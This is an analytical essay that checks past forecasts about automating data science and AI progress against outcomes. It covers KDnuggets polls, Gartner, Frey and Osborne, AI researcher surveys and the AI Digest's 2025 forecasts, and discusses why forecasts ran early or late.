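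In 2017 KDnuggets asked a different question, when demand for data scientists and machine-learning experts would begin to decline, and nearly 1,200 people voted. *When Will Demand for Data Scientists/Machine Learning Experts Peak?* gives four to six years (2021 to 2023) as the most common answer and eight to nine years (2025 to 2026) as the median. Whether the voters were right depends on the measure of demand. US job postings for data and analytics have fallen since 2020, which supports their prediction, but the US government still expects the number of data scientists to grow by a third by 2035.

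Opinion had shifted by 2021. After a blog post predicted that data scientists would be extinct in ten years, KDnuggets asked its readers about demand for them over the same period. *Relax! Data Scientists will not go extinct in 10 years* (2021) reported that about 70% of more than 3,800 voters expected demand to rise, and over 90% expected the role to change. The demand prediction can't be judged until 2031, and the prediction about the role is almost certain to come true because it doesn't specify a change.

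These voters chose to take part, so they don't represent data scientists in general. About 60% of the 2017 voters had two years' experience or less. Those with more than 16 years were the most likely to think demand would not fall for at least 25 years. In 2020, 73% of Asian voters but only 53% of North American voters expected automation within ten years. Asian readers cast 17% of the votes that year and 55% in 2021, so the polls' results could shift even if nobody changed their mind. The 2015 majority was only 51%, and even a random sample of 255 people would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the figure could easily have been 48%.

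### Gartner's 40%

In January 2017, the consultancy Gartner predicted that "more than 40 percent of data science tasks will be automated by 2020". Gartner's *More Than 40 Percent of Data Science Tasks Will Be Automated* (2017) also predicted that by 2019 "citizen data scientists" would produce a larger amount of advanced analysis than professional data scientists. Gartner uses that term for people who build predictive or other advanced models but whose main job is outside statistics and analytics.

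Neither prediction included a way to measure it. If AutoML could choose the method and do the computing by 2020, it covered two of the five stages of a study, or 40%, just short of the predicted "more than 40". Those two stages would be a much smaller share of the hours spent on a study.

The second prediction is no easier to check, because the release does not say how to measure the amount of advanced analysis. Gartner could have counted models, reports or hours. In October 2019, Gartner's *Five Major Trends Shaping the Evolution of Analytics and Business Intelligence* (2019) repeated the prediction with the date "by 2020" and did not mention the earlier date, "by 2019". A reader can't tell whether the deadline moved, because "by 2019" could mean the end of 2019 and "by 2020" the start of 2020.

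Gartner also said that every advanced data science project would still need at least one or two data scientists. That claim has been more accurate than the two numerical predictions, though it had no deadline.

### Frey and Osborne's probabilities

*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) made the most famous prediction of this kind, that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation. It put the chance that computers could do the whole job at 22% for statisticians, 48% for computer programmers and 99% for data entry keyers.

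*Behind the headline number* (Coelli and Borland, 2019) explains where such figures came from. Frey and Osborne met machine-learning experts at Oxford, and together they read descriptions of 70 occupations and labelled 37 as fully automatable and the other 33 as not. A statistical model then related these labels to nine features of each job, such as originality, persuasion and finger dexterity, and used them to estimate the probability of automation for 702 occupations. Frey and Osborne classed occupations at 70% or above as high risk, and these employed 47% of US workers.

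The experts had to assume that "big data" was available for each job. Coelli and Borland object that collecting the information is a large part of many skilled jobs, as it is in data analysis.

For a rough comparison, the table below shows Bureau of Labor Statistics job counts for May 2012 and May 2025 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). The row for data entry keyers instead covers May 2011 and May 2021.

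| Occupation | Probability given in 2013 | Jobs before | Jobs after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data entry keyers | 99% | 211,200 | 147,170 | −30% |
| Insurance underwriters | 99% | 91,810 | 105,420 | +15% |
| Accountants and auditors | 94% | 1,129,340 | 1,449,500 | +28% |
| Market research analysts and marketing specialists | 61% | 392,740 | 899,580 | +129% |
| Computer programmers | 48% | 316,790 | 92,230 | −71% |
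| Statisticians | 22% | 25,570 | 29,030 | +14% |
| Software developers | 4% (applications), 13% (systems) | 978,040 | 1,687,890 | +73% |
| All occupations | – | 130.3 million | 155.5 million | +19% |

The first four occupations in the table were among the 37 that the experts had labelled fully automatable. Three of them grew, two faster than the workforce. The number of data entry keyers fell, but not steadily, as a later Bureau of Labor Statistics count was higher, at 154,230.

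Programmer employment fell the most, though programmers' probability was only 48%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2011* defines programmers as people who write code from specifications that software developers or others draw up. The number of developers rose by 710,000 over the period, more than three times the loss of programmers, and the two groups together grew by 37%. Some programmers probably became developers or got that title for the same work, so the 71% fall overstates how much programming work disappeared. The growth in statisticians is also hard to interpret, because data scientists got their own category in the meantime.

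It would be unfair to judge the 47% as a forecast of job losses, because Frey and Osborne wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate" how many jobs computers would replace. They considered only what the technology could do over an unspecified number of years, "perhaps over the next decade or two", which means by some point between 2023 and 2033. Coelli and Borland therefore used a less demanding test, checking whether the probabilities helped to explain which occupations grew and which shrank between 2013 and 2018. They found that the probabilities added nothing to an older method that sorts jobs by whether they are routine and whether they are manual.

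*Oops, the Predicted 47 Percent of Job Loss From AI Didn't Happen* (2022), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, extended the comparison to the end of 2021 and found a correlation of only 0.26 between the risk score and job loss. That accounts for about 7% of the variation in job loss between occupations. A 2022 Bureau of Labor Statistics review also found little sign that job losses had sped up in the occupations that writers on automation cite as examples.

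The probabilities look too low for some other jobs. Frey and Osborne thought that originality would protect creative work, and gave writers and software developers about a 4% chance of automation. Language models now draft text and write code well. By Anthropic's measure, use of Claude covers a larger share of programmers' tasks than of data entry keyers' tasks, though Frey and Osborne had rated the keyers' risk twice as high.

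Other researchers estimated that a much smaller share of jobs was at risk. Frey, in *Automation and the future of work*, mentions one study that put the share at 9% and an OECD study that put it at 14%.

### What AI researchers expected in 2023

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Each respondent was asked about four of 39 milestones and gave three pairs of a year and a probability for each. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. A milestone counted as feasible once one of the best-funded laboratories could achieve it within a year if it chose to, so these were forecasts of capability alone.

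The researchers gave each of two milestones close to analysts' work at least a 50% chance of being reached by 2028: coding a whole payment processing site from scratch, and fine-tuning a language model (training an existing model further for a particular purpose) without help. AI probably reached the second by the end of 2025. METR's RE-Bench has seven machine-learning problems, including fine-tuning GPT-2, and is scored so that human experts get 1. The best AI score at the end of 2025 was 1.13, according to Epoch AI, but it covered only five of the problems.

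The payment site milestone is harder to date. METR found that agents can finish tasks that take people about a working week, which suggests that AI can now build a basic site. A secure commercial site would take a team much longer, and the summary of the milestone does not specify which kind counts.

A milestone that arrives two or three years before the median forecast is not a serious miss, because the researchers had allowed some chance of it. Progress in mathematics surprised them much more. Solving a Millennium Prize problem was one of the few milestones they expected to take more than ten years. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems, that he had found with Claude. He guided the approach, so a strict judge might not count it as a solution by AI alone.

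Researchers have also been too optimistic, at least by their own later estimates. Eighteen of the milestones had appeared in a similar survey in 2016, and the later surveys put 15 of them further in the future than the 2016 survey had.

### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

Grace and colleagues also asked one group of respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. They asked another group when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both groups had to ignore whether anyone would adopt the machines. Respondents forecast a 50% chance of machines reaching this point by 2047 for all tasks and by 2116 for all occupations.

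These dates are hard to reconcile. A job consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task should also be able to do every job, or be close to it. Yet the answers are 69 years apart, and the surveys of 2016 and 2022 had gaps of 75 and 104 years. Grace and colleagues don't know the reason. The occupations group had first estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, and had thought of a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking about particular jobs, such as surgeon or priest, may make full automation seem further away than the phrase "every task" does. The tasks group, unlike the occupations group, was also told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

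The forecasts also depended on how the question was asked. Half of the respondents gave years for set probabilities, and the other half gave probabilities for set years. For all tasks, the first group's 50% date was 17 years away and the second group's was 34 years away.

It is too early to check the 2047 and 2116 forecasts, but at least one must be badly wrong unless the researchers meant different things by tasks and jobs. The 2047 date is also unstable. The forecast was 2061 in 2016 and 2060 in 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in 2023, just after the launch of ChatGPT.

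### A panel's forecast that failed within weeks

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, whose 2050 date for AGI appears in the previous section, also makes short-range forecasts. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, its members forecast the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a difficult programming test. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

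The experts' forecast was too low, but the test had very few problems. According to a reader's comment under the institute's post, there were 15, and the best earlier models had solved one each. The experts' forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. A model that could solve 14% of such problems on average would solve five or more out of 15 about 5% of the time, so the gap is unlikely to be luck. The same reader thought the improvement was smaller than it looked, because the earlier models had together solved three different problems and GPT-5.2 added only two.

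The institute had found similar errors in earlier work. Both subject experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The panel may also have underestimated how quickly time horizons would grow. The median expert expected AI to reach 80% success on eight-hour software tasks in 2030. Naam's benchmark-based estimate would mean that it had already done so by October 2026, though his estimate from OpenAI's real work was far lower.

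### Forecasts for 2025, scored in full

At the end of 2024 the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, invited its followers to forecast 2025. Epoch AI reviewed the answers of the 421 people who took part. These are the median forecasts for the questions with a numerical answer:

| Question | Level when the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
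| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

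The forecasters did well on benchmarks. Their predictions were nearly exact on two, too low on two and too high on one. Some had expected slow progress on Cybench because they thought AI companies would not want to advertise models that were good at hacking.

They did much worse on revenue. The $4.7 billion starting point relied on an August figure for OpenAI, and the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Revenue grew 4.8-fold from there, whereas tripling, the high end of what many forecasters expected, would have brought it to only $19.2 billion.

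The survey also had questions about whether OpenAI would raise its own rating of the danger from its models. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose. A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the average of

(probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Here the three terms are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, and their average is 0.26. Someone who always answered 50% would have scored 0.25. Three questions prove little, but the forecasters' skill with benchmarks did not obviously carry over to this.

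Accuracy on benchmarks also didn't depend much on people's long-run expectations. Half of the forecasters thought that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and Epoch AI found that this half did about as well on the survey as the rest. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* argues that since the group was about right on benchmarks, its 2030 date might "naively" be on track too. But if people with later dates forecast 2025 equally well, we can't use the 2025 results to judge whose long-range date is right. Someone can correctly predict next year's benchmark scores but be wrong about how much those scores matter for real work.

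### The results together

| Who and when | Claim | Deadline | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDnuggets voters, 2015 | Software does most expert data science (51% of voters) | 2025 | It did some model fitting, not most expert work | Too early, if "expert" means PhD-level work of 2015 |
| KDnuggets voters, 2017 | Demand for data scientists begins to fall | 2025–2026 (median) | Postings fell, but official projections show growth | Depends on the measure |
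| Gartner, 2017 | Software does over 40% of data science tasks | 2020 | No agreed way to count tasks | Not scorable |
| Gartner, 2017 and 2019 | Citizen data scientists out-produce professionals | 2019, then 2020 | No agreed measure of output | Not scorable |
| Frey and Osborne, 2013 | Computers could do 47% of US jobs | 2023–2033 | Probabilities barely related to job losses | Not a jobs forecast, and poor if used as one |
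| KDnuggets voters, 2020 | Software does most expert data science | 2028–2029 (median) | – | Open |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | AI can fine-tune a language model alone | 2028 (50% chance) | Probably feasible in 2025 | Somewhat late |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | AI can do all tasks, all jobs | 2047, 2116 (50% chance) | – | Open, but hard to reconcile |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, 2025 | 14% on hard coding problems | 2026 | At least 33% | Too low |
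| AI Digest forecasters, 2024–25 | Five benchmark scores | End of 2025 | Two nearly exact, two higher, one lower | Good |
| AI Digest forecasters, 2024–25 | $16 billion in AI revenue | End of 2025 | $30.4 billion | Too low |

### Do people expect capability too late and adoption too early?

The record of earlier predictions only partly supports the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's view, quoted by Epoch AI, that models become impressive as fast as the optimists predict but useful only as fast as the sceptics predict. If that were a general rule, forecasts would tend to put new capabilities too late and their adoption too early.

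Recent forecasts of AI capability have tended to predict progress later than it came. The panel's experts were too low on programming, and both they and superforecasters had been too low on three earlier tests. The AI Digest's forecasters were too low on two benchmarks out of five. Even the AI Futures Project, which expects faster progress than almost anyone, was surprised by the speed-up it reported in November 2026. But the 2015 poll and Gale's 1987 forecast, both partly about capability, predicted progress too early.

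Adoption forecasts are also split. People who read Frey and Osborne's 47% as a forecast of job losses expected those losses too early. The AI Digest's forecasters expected the public to worry about technology sooner than it did. Revenue, however, grew faster than forecast, and it is the best measure of adoption of the three, since customers don't usually pay billions for systems they don't use.

A prediction's scope explains its error better than whether it was about capability or adoption. Forecasts of a single number a year ahead tended to be close or too low, while forecasts that a whole occupation would be replaced tended to be too early. This makes sense for data analysis, because benchmark scores can rise quickly once models improve at one stage of the work, but replacing an analyst requires AI to do all five. Revenue can also grow when people use AI for a few stages and do the rest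 themselves.

The two kinds of forecast also came from different people, which makes them harder to compare. Readers of an AI newsletter made the accurate benchmark forecasts, and three quarters of them thought there was more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to something as bad as human extinction. They follow AI closely and expect it to move fast. The institute's panel of scientists, economists and industry leaders made more cautious forecasts, which were too low. The newsletter's readers will do better again if the next few years resemble 2025, but the panel will do better if progress stalls.

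### Which predictions people remember

Whether an old prediction is still quoted also has little to do with how typical it was. Frey and Osborne quote the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's 1970 prediction that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human would exist in three to eight years. Writers still repeat it because it was so wrong, but they rarely quote researchers who said in 1970 that such a machine would take a long time.

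Suppose 100 experts each predict the year of some milestone, and their median is 2040. If newspapers quote only the five who say 2030 or earlier, and the milestone arrives in 2040, readers will conclude that experts predicted it at least ten years too soon, even though the median was exactly right.

Frey and Osborne's 47% figure benefited from the same effect. It was more quotable than their statement that they were not estimating actual job losses. By August 2019, according to Coelli and Borland, their work had more than 4,100 citations on Google Scholar, and other researchers had applied its probabilities to countries from Finland to South Africa.

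The AI Digest's survey largely avoids this problem because its organisers fixed the questions before anyone knew the answers and published both the hits and the misses. They left only one question unscored, about how well models could persuade people, because OpenAI had dropped that category from its ratings. The predictions in the table that were clearly too early come from polls and headlines that people remembered, and most of those that were too late come from panels with fixed questions. Part of the apparent shift from predicting too early to predicting too late could therefore reflect which predictions survived, rather than a change in how people forecast.
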